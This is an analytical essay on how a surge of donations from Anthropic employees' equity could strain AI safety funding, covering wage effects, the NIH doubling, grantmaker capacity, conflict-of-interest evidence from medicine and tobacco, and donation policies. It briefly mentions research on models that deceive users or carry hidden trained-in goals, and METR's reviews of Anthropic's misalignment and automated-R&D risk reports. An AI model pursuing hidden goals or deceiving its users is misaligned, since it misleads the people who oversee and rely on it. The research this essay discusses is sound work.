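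New organisations need founders, though. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, describes top talent as the bottleneck and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. MATS (2026) added a founder track to its autumn programme. There is little hard evidence on how scarce founders are. Perhaps a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, and no incubator has published figures showing that it can't find good candidates.

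Anthropic's listing may itself produce some founders. An engineer with several million dollars of vested shares can afford to leave for a nonprofit salary once the lockup ends. Coefficient believes that many people at the labs could do more good by starting their own projects.

### Why bigger budgets can mostly raise pay

If funders want more researchers than exist, groups will bid against each other for the same people. Economists measure how strongly the number of workers responds to pay with the elasticity of labour supply, *e*. A 1% rise in pay draws in *e*% more workers. If pay is *w*, headcount is proportional to

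*w*^*e*.

Total spending is pay multiplied by headcount, so it is proportional to

*w*^(1 + *e*).

Solving for headcount, it grows with spending to the power *e*/(1 + *e*), while pay grows with spending to the power 1/(1 + *e*). The results for a tenfold increase in spending are:

| Elasticity | Number of people | Pay per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
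| 2 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 5 | 6.8 times | 1.5 times |

A field of 1,000 people paid $300,000 each costs $300 million a year. If its budget rose to $3 billion and pay stayed the same, it would employ 10,000 people. If the number of people willing to work in it rose only in proportion to pay (a labor supply elasticity of 1), it would employ about 3,200, at nearly $950,000 each.

Nobody has measured the elasticity of labor supply for AI safety, and it surely differs between jobs. It is probably high for software engineers, since safety groups employ a tiny share of them, and low for people who have spent years on alignment. It also rises over time, as students choose their subjects and experienced staff change careers. The model is therefore most worrying if funding jumps suddenly.

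Some spending on higher pay is useful, because it can keep good people from leaving for the labs or attract people who would otherwise have made models more powerful. But some recruits will come from other safety jobs. If nonprofits hire 1,000 people and 300 of them come from the labs' safety teams or government institutes, the world gains only 700 safety workers. Alexander Berger of Coefficient told Smith that the government institutes already struggle to keep staff.

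The economist Austan Goolsbee found the same effect across American research. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), he compared federal research spending with the earnings scientists and engineers reported in census surveys. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of scientists responds slowly to new funding, so when the government spent more, their pay rose significantly, especially in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

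Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy could be 30% to 50% too high because they counted higher pay as more research. Pay also rose at firms that received no federal money, which made their research more expensive. AI safety donors could have a similar effect on the government institutes, whose salaries are harder to raise.

### What happened when Congress doubled medical research

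Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion to $27.1 billion. Universities built laboratories and hired scientists who would need NIH grants to pay for their work. Then the budget stopped growing, and inflation began to reduce what it could buy.

Applications to the NIH for research project grants rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to about 46,000 in 2006. The share it funded stayed near 30% while its budget was doubling but fell to about 20% by 2006. Scientists spent more of their time writing proposals, and those without an established laboratory found it especially hard to get started.

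The shortage arose even though Congress hadn't made deep cuts. Suppose a funder makes four-year grants and its budget grows by 15% a year, about the NIH's rate during the doubling. When growth stops, the only money for new grants comes from expiring ones, which the funder made when its budget was smaller. The amount available for new grants falls by about a third in one year, although total spending hasn't fallen.

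In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen argued that the rapid rise and abrupt slowdown in NIH funding had created large adjustment problems, and that steadier growth would have been better. Bruce Alberts and three other senior scientists were still describing the consequences in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (2014), where they estimated that the NIH could buy at least 25% less than in 2003.

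The doubling paid for a great deal of research, but AI safety can learn from what happened afterwards. Redwood Research's new grant lasts two years and Epoch's three. If total funding has stopped growing when these grants end, renewing them will use money that newer groups were counting on.

AI safety is also more exposed to a sudden loss of funding than medical research was. The NIH's budget flattened, whereas a fall in Anthropic's share price could sharply cut several donors' giving at once. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when some people left their jobs to start safety projects with money from FTX's charitable fund, which collapsed within months.

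### Where large sums could go

Optimists reply that the wage model assumes donors are buying only people's time, while safety research increasingly depends on computing power. MATS gives each fellow in its autumn programme $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. The field buys too little computing power to affect its price much.

Redwood's grant is harder to explain by hiring alone. At more than $35 million a year, it would pay for at least 117 people at $300,000 each, and Redwood had ten staff in the 2025 count. Redwood may grow quickly, but the grant probably also pays for far more computing and higher salaries, since Coefficient has encouraged its grantees to budget for both.

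Including computing power in the wage model raises the output that a larger budget can buy, but higher pay still limits the gain. Suppose people and computing matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of one multiplied by the other. With an elasticity of 1, a tenfold budget buys ten times the computing and 3.2 times the people. Output rises about 5.6 times, compared with 3.2 times in the model without computing, but nearly half of the potential gain is still lost to higher pay.

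AI systems that do research could change this more. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that many employees of frontier labs expected full automation of AI research within a year or two. Once a model can run a whole study, a donor can buy more research by paying for more computing. People would still have to choose the questions and check the answers, and checking matters more than usual in a field that studies whether models can deceive their users. A group with five good supervisors might use ten times as many AI agents as it does now, but probably not a thousand times as many.

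Prizes need fewer grantmakers, because the donor pays only for a result. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built spacecraft that could carry people, and the competing teams together spent about ten times that. A prize suits a problem with a clear test of success, such as finding a hidden goal that someone has deliberately trained into a model. Prizes are a poor fit for alignment in general because a judge can't easily verify that a very capable model is safe.

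Security and biodefence can take larger sums. Many experienced security professionals work outside AI safety, and they can protect a lab's model files without years of alignment research. Biodefence money can also buy equipment, such as air filters or machines that test wastewater for new diseases. Coefficient's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million in the first part of 2026.

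Some of this growth comes from using a broader definition of AI safety funding. As with SecureBio's outbreak detection, most of the cost of a mask stockpile falls outside the definition used here. Donors may still be right to buy the masks, but if the field can spend $5 billion only by counting them, it can't spend that much on making AI systems safe.

The optimists' most convincing point is that groups' capacity to use money well depends on the funding they expect. A director who is confident of three years' income can hire managers first and then researchers, while one with money for a year will sensibly hire neither. Funders haven't always made planning easy. When UK AISI announced its first 60 grants, it said the next round would open in the summer, but its page *The Alignment Project* says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

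### Whether grantmakers can keep up

Recent experience partly tests the optimists' claim, because funders have had a strong reason to add grantmakers. In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker made a quick estimate that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants full-time. Manifund listed 109 staff at 11 funders in mid-2026, but that seems to include people who don't assess grants themselves.

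Dividing the $1.85 billion expected for 2026 among 30 to 60 people gives $31 million to $62 million each. Muehlhauser's guess that a new recruit would move more than $30 million in the first year is at the low end of that range. In the most extreme case, Manifund listed two staff at the OpenAI Foundation for an expected $250 million, which is another reason to doubt that the Foundation will give that much to safety this year.

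Grantmaking teams have grown fast, though they started very small. Longview Philanthropy went from four AI grantmakers to ten in a year. Coefficient's technical safety team grew from one grant investigator to three in 2025, and its grants rose from $40 million to more than $140 million. Coefficient's staff judged that the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. They were assessing their own work, and it will take years to see what the research achieved, but their judgment is the best evidence that the field had good opportunities that grantmakers hadn't yet examined.

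Coefficient Giving also gave over 50% more across all causes in 2025 than in 2024, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. By early September 2026, it had already spent more than twice its 2025 total.

Coefficient managed this partly by changing its approval process, so that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its lead investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million for him to start an AI safety research institute. Its grants have also become bigger. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

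Large grants save staff time, since checking a $20 million proposal doesn't take 20 times as long as checking a $1 million one. But they tend to go to groups the funder already knows, and a mistake wastes more money. Coefficient most wants to do work like finding a founder for a project that doesn't exist yet, which takes far more staff time per dollar.

Hiring remains difficult. Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than planned in its recruitment rounds. Critics replied to Muehlhauser that this may reflect the funder's standards more than a real shortage. One pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people from the community for a month or two to allocate millions of dollars using common sense. Muehlhauser answered that these recruits mostly choose among existing applications, which is quicker than creating new projects.

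Muehlhauser also disagreed with a former colleague who had said that grantmakers needed at least six years' experience. Coefficient has hired several people straight from university, and he said they directed a lot of money within 18 months. A reader noted that the hires he cited had all studied at Harvard or Oxford. If good grantmakers can start that young, funders could consider many more candidates, though each recruit also needs an experienced manager.

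Coefficient's current spending and the central estimate for the new money add up to $3 billion a year by 2028. To distribute that much, the field would need 100 grantmakers if each handled $30 million a year. Reaching 100 in two years would take annual growth of 29% from a starting point of 60, or 83% from 30. Longview and Coefficient's technical team both recently grew faster than that. The number of grantmakers limits spending now, but by 2028 the supply of experienced researchers and managers will probably limit it more, because funders can't create them by hiring.

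On this evidence, the field could probably put $3 billion a year to good use by 2028 if the increase is gradual and much of it pays for computing and security. If funding reached the $8.4 billion a year implied by the most generous assumptions about Anthropic's employees, much of it would go to higher pay or weaker projects, or stay in accounts until better options appeared. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, speaking about donors generally, warned that deploying philanthropic money is hard, and AI safety has fewer easy options than most causes.

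GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, has a much simpler task. According to Pollard, it still spent months identifying what would stop it from growing quickly, and one barrier was the supply of phones. Giving $1,000 each to a million households would cost $1 billion, and a $15 phone for every household would add $15 million. GiveDirectly usually deducts the price of the phone from the first payment.

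GiveDirectly's president, Nick Allardice, told Pollard that he felt "cautious optimism" but couldn't foresee the future. If the donations don't come, GiveDirectly can hand out its spare phones later, but a safety group that has hired 50 researchers will have to let them go.

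## Whether the source of funding changes what safety groups say

A safety group that has hired 50 researchers with one donor's money has a strong reason not to annoy that donor. Nobody has measured how lab-linked donations affect what AI safety groups publish, because most of the donations haven't happened yet. But researchers have studied company money in medicine for decades, and they have found that it affects what studies say in ways readers usually can't detect in any single study.

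### Company money in medical research

The standard review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence network Cochrane. It combined 75 papers that each compared drug or medical device studies funded by manufacturers with studies funded by others. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

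| What the review compared | Sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 times as often | 1.19 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Authors' overall conclusion favours the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 times as often | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |

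Suppose 50 of every 100 independent studies favour a drug. If sponsored studies are 1.27 times as likely to favour it, about 64 of every 100 would. Most of those 64 would have been favourable regardless of who paid for them, and a reader can't tell from an individual paper whether it is one of the extra 14.

Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they randomised patients or followed them up, and sponsored studies were better at hiding who got which treatment. The bias seems to come from decisions that ordinary quality checks miss, such as which rival drug to test against and at what dose. Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) found that when company-sponsored trials compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, the sponsor's own drug came out ahead in 90% of them, even though the competing drugs can't all be the best.

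Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence in their review as moderate in quality for results, low for conclusions and very low for harms. Companies may also pay for trials mainly when a drug already looks promising, which would produce more favorable results without any bias. But that doesn't explain why sponsored studies more often had conclusions that their results didn't support.

Adding other funders might reduce any influence that lab-equity money has on what safety groups say. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 highly cited trials (92%) funded only by industry, and in 85 of 106 (80%) funded partly by industry. All of these trials had some industry funding, so they can't show what results a fully independent group would have reported.

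### The tobacco council and the Johnson & Johnson fortune

In January 1954, American cigarette companies promised to pay for independent research on smoking and health. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, had a board of outside scientists who chose most of the grants. Grantees published in ordinary journals, and much of their work was sound.

The council mostly funded research on basic biology and other possible causes of cancer, not on the harm cigarettes do. The companies could then tell the public that research was continuing and the question was still open. Their lawyers also chose "special projects" that bypassed the scientific board. The companies agreed to close the council in a 1998 settlement with American states, and in 2006 a federal judge found that they had used it to help deceive the public.

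When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the council's grantees in 1991, the great majority of those who replied believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. These beliefs didn't matter to the companies as long as the scientists worked on other questions.

Money had a much more visible effect on people who wrote directly about the disputed question. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Some of those authors may have held that view before the industry paid them, but the literature would be just as one-sided for readers.

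The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation is a more encouraging precedent. Robert Wood Johnson II, who had run Johnson & Johnson for decades, left the foundation shares in the company that were worth about $1.2 billion in 1972, when the foundation became a national funder. A former president of the company chaired the foundation's board in its early years. The foundation nevertheless became one of the most respected health funders in the United States, and from 1991 it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on reducing smoking.

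A fortune in one company's shares can pay for work that has little to do with that company's interests. But the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's smoking campaign targeted a different industry, and Johnson & Johnson later sold nicotine replacement products itself. Large grants to study the harms of Johnson & Johnson's own products, such as its talcum powder, would be closer to what AI safety groups need from Anthropic's shareholders, but the foundation's best-known programmes didn't fund such research.

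### How far gifts from employees resemble sponsorship

A drug company that sponsors a trial often designs it, owns the data and has a say over publication, but an Anthropic engineer who recommends a grant from a donor-advised fund (DAF) normally has none of these powers. Some donors also want tougher rules for their employers. Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, says on its *Donate* page that it has received gifts from ordinary employees at every frontier lab who "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated".

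Employees' gifts should therefore have a smaller effect on work a group has already decided to do than industry funding has on drug trials. The tobacco council is a better guide to the risk that donors will fund honest research but not research on awkward questions. The tobacco companies planned this, but Anthropic's employees could produce the same result without planning to.

Anthropic itself has some of a sponsor's powers, even over groups it doesn't pay. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback and kept all their conclusions. According to Mowshowitz, METR questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low. The veto still resembles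 a drug company's contract with researchers more than any employee's donation does, because the reviewers knew about it while they were writing.

### What recent criticism of Anthropic shows

METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's account of how much AI speeds up its research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the speedup. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

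In November, METR concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about how to describe a speedup close to a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

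This is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a lab that controls its access. But METR doesn't accept money from the lab's staff, so it is weak evidence about groups that do.

The Center for AI Safety was much harsher. On 18 November, the day before the listing, it released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and by its own count more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. Jaan Tallinn, a large Anthropic shareholder, sits on the center's board, but that did not stop it from criticizing the company. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has also advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, so Anthropic's defenders can point to a conflict of interest in the other direction.

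Encode is the most useful case because it does take money from lab employees. It co-sponsored SB 53, California's 2025 law on transparency at large AI developers. This is only limited evidence of independence from those donors, because Anthropic supported the law too. But Nathan Calvin, who became known as Encode's general counsel, wrote the list of nine criticisms that Dario Amodei answered in October. Encode's donation page doesn't show how much lab employees give. The amount matters because a group risks little by offending donors who supply only a small part of its budget.

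All of this rules out the strongest version of the charge, that lab-linked wealth has already silenced the field, but it can't rule out a weaker one, that groups drop some projects and donors never fund others. If safety groups would have published 20 critical reports without the money and published 14 with it, outsiders would see the 14 and conclude that the critics were thriving.

Medicine had the same problem and solved part of it by looking at records from before publication. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) obtained US regulators' files on 74 antidepressant trials. The regulators had judged 38 positive, and companies published 37 of those. Of the other 36, companies published three as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and left 22 unpublished. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the regulators had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

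AI safety has no equivalent record. Evaluators could create one by registering each planned assessment before they know the result. A register would show which assessments were never published, but it would miss projects that a director rejects before registration and critics who never get initial funding.

Once employees can give more freely in 2027, researchers could also compare groups that accept their money with groups that refuse it. Researchers would have to track each group from before the gifts, because the groups that accept the money may already have been friendlier to the labs.

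### Donation policies in December 2026

| Group | What it excludes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| METR | AI companies' money, and gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees" | Free use of labs' models; gifts from labs' outside investors |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Money from "organizations directly involved in the development and deployment of frontier AI"; currently also "personal donations from employees of such companies" | Gifts from labs' outside investors |
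| Encode | "corporations, foreign governments, or executives at frontier AI companies" | Gifts from rank-and-file lab employees |
| Epoch AI | No exclusion stated on its funding page | Contracts with labs; gifts from their staff |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI | No published policy on lab employees' gifts when Transformer checked in March 2026 | Unclear |

METR has become stricter over time about accepting money from lab employees. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Beth Barnes, once described a policy that allowed gifts from individual lab employees but excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of METR's funding. The policy that METR gave Transformer in March 2026 still excluded only some lab employees, though METR said it was usually stricter in practice. The rule in METR's *Why donate?* now covers every employee of a frontier lab. It also covers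 donations made "at the direction of" an employee, which matters because a grant from a donor-advised fund legally comes from the fund's sponsor, not from the employee who recommended it.

The rule doesn't mention shareholders who work elsewhere. METR lists among its supporters Schmidt Sciences, co-founded by the early Anthropic investor Eric Schmidt, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. METR would therefore refuse a small donation from a junior engineer at OpenAI but can accept a large grant funded by a billionaire shareholder in Anthropic. POGO, a watchdog that investigates the US government, has a stricter rule. Its *Editorial independence policy* rules out money from "anyone who stands to benefit financially from our work". Taken literally, this would exclude a donor with an ordinary index fund, so an AI group that adopted it would need to exempt holdings below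 a set size.

Tarbell also refuses anonymous gifts above $10,000, according to its fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. This helps it check who its donors are, but it also means Tarbell can't use anonymity to keep journalists from trying to please large donors. Its exclusions haven't protected it from suspicion. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) drew attention to Coefficient Giving's support for the journalists Tarbell places at outlets such as Time, Bloomberg and The Verge.

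Epoch AI is much more open to labs' money. Its *Support us* page lists work for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do. Before it takes a contract, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It also names donors who give $70,000 or more.

Epoch AI was too late in disclosing that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's test of advanced mathematics. OpenAI was also the only AI company with access to the test. Epoch admits on its *What is Epoch* page that it disclosed the funding too narrowly and that the exclusive access reduced confidence in the scores of OpenAI's models. Readers had reason to doubt those scores even if they were accurate. Epoch has since promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and to give AI companies equal access.

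Safety groups can no longer assume that philanthropic funding keeps them independent if the donors are a lab's own staff. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* presents philanthropic funding as a way to stay independent, a common view that was reasonable when the alternative was a contract with a lab.

### What each safeguard can fix

The table shows how well six safeguards address three problems: donors deciding which work gets done, grantees holding back criticism, and grantees or funders gaining when a lab's share price rises.

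| Safeguard | Choice of work | Self-censorship | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing the money | No help, and may make it worse | Strong for those donors | Strong for donated shares |
| Cap per source | Little | Moderate | Moderate |
| Pool with independent grantmakers | Depends on the pool's remit | Strong against any one donor | Only if the pool sells its shares |
| Disclosure | None | Weak | Reveals it |
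| Immediate sale of donated shares | None | None | Strong for the grantee |
| Long unconditional grant | None | Strong until renewal approaches | None |

Refusing money from lab equity works best for a group whose main product is its judgment of the labs, but it also makes that group a smaller part of the field. An evaluator with a steady $20 million budget would get about 1.1% of the $1.85 billion that donors are expected to give in 2026. If funding reached $3 billion and the evaluator accepted none of the new money, its share would fall to 0.7%, while groups that donors in the labs prefer would grow.

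Capping each donor's share of a group's revenue limits the damage an angry donor can do by withdrawing. Zach Graves, president of the technology think tank FAI, says in The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* that no single funder provides more than 10% of the group's revenue. Losing 10% of a year's budget removes about five weeks of spending, while losing half removes six months. But eight Anthropic employees who each gave 10% would together supply 80% of the budget, so a cap has to count gifts from one lab's staff, and any matching shares, as a single source.

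Pooled funds can hide donors from grantees and leave grant decisions to someone else. But outside scientists chose most of the tobacco council's grants, and the companies still got what they wanted, so independent grantmakers need control over a pool's subject as well as its individual grants. Donors could also set aside part of the money for the labs' critics. If Anthropic's staff gave safety groups the estimated $1.4 billion a year, 5% would be $70 million, enough to fund about 160 groups the size of PauseAI US.

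**Disclosure** helps readers more than it restrains the people who disclose. In the study of highly cited trials, results favoured the sponsor 90% of the time when researchers had published their full protocol and 84% of the time when they hadn't, a difference that could easily be chance. An experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) suggests that disclosure can increase bias. Volunteers advised other people on the value of the coins in a jar. Advisers who earned more when the other person guessed accurately suggested about $16 on average, and those who earned more when the other person guessed too high suggested about $20. When advisers with the second incentive had to disclose it, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

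That was a short game between strangers, whereas a safety group has a reputation to protect. Outsiders still need disclosure to enforce any of the other safeguards, since they can't check a cap, for example, without knowing how much each donor gave.

A grantee that sells donated shares immediately no longer has a direct interest in the lab's success, but it can acquire the same interest through its own investments. Epoch puts part of its reserves into AI and semiconductor stocks as a form of mission hedging. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, by contrast, bars staff from owning individual stocks in companies they cover, or funds that specialise in AI. An evaluator of the labs should adopt the same rule, because even a small holding gives its opponents an easy argument against it.

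Long unconditional grants make it safer for a group to publish bad news, but only until renewal talks begin. If those talks start a year before the money runs out, a three-year grant gives the group two years in which no donor is deciding whether to renew its funding, while a one-year grant gives it none.

Only refusing funding or using the right kind of pooled fund has much effect on which safety work exists, and refusing may make the mix of work worse. No grantee can solve that problem alone, because the mix depends on every donor's choices.

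### Deciding on a $6 million gift

A hypothetical evaluator has a budget of $5 million, about 17 staff and $1 million in reserve. It publishes reports on several labs but isn't one of Anthropic's formal reviewers. In the summer of 2027, an early Anthropic employee offers it $6 million from a donor-advised fund. Of that, $1.5 million came from the employee's own shares and $4.5 million from Anthropic's three-to-one match.

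The evaluator would refuse the whole gift under METR's rule or Tarbell's. Encode's rule is harder to apply because the donor isn't an executive, but $4.5 million of the gift started out as a corporation's shares. On a strict reading, the evaluator could accept only the other $1.5 million.

The director should work out what happens if the evaluator publishes a damaging report on Anthropic and the donor never gives again:

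| | Accept $6 million over three years | Accept $1.5 million over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Added each year | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Share of the new budget | 29% | 9% |
| New staff, at $300,000 each | 6 or 7 | 1 or 2 |
| How long reserves could replace the gift | 6 months | 2 years |

With the larger gift, the director would be thinking about six or seven colleagues' jobs while editing every report on Anthropic. The evaluator could easily manage without the smaller gift. But turning down the other $4.5 million would mean five fewer researchers for three years, a significant loss for a group with so few staff.

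It would be reasonable for the board to accept the $1.5 million on four conditions:

- The DAF's sponsor sells the shares first and pays the whole sum in cash at the start.
- The donor attaches no conditions and sees no drafts.
- The evaluator publishes the amount, the donor's employer and the fact that it declined the match.
- Gifts from Anthropic's staff, taken together, stay below 10% of the budget.

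The last condition leaves almost no room for a second Anthropic donor until the budget grows. Before signing, the board should also publish any nearly finished report on Anthropic, so that nobody can suspect it was changed because of the gift. The employee could send the remaining $4.5 million to a pool whose grantmakers are free to fund people who want Anthropic to stop.

If Anthropic later asked the evaluator to become a formal reviewer, the evaluator should either return any unspent money from the company's staff or decline the appointment. Even $500,000 a year from them would give critics a reason to dismiss a favourable review.
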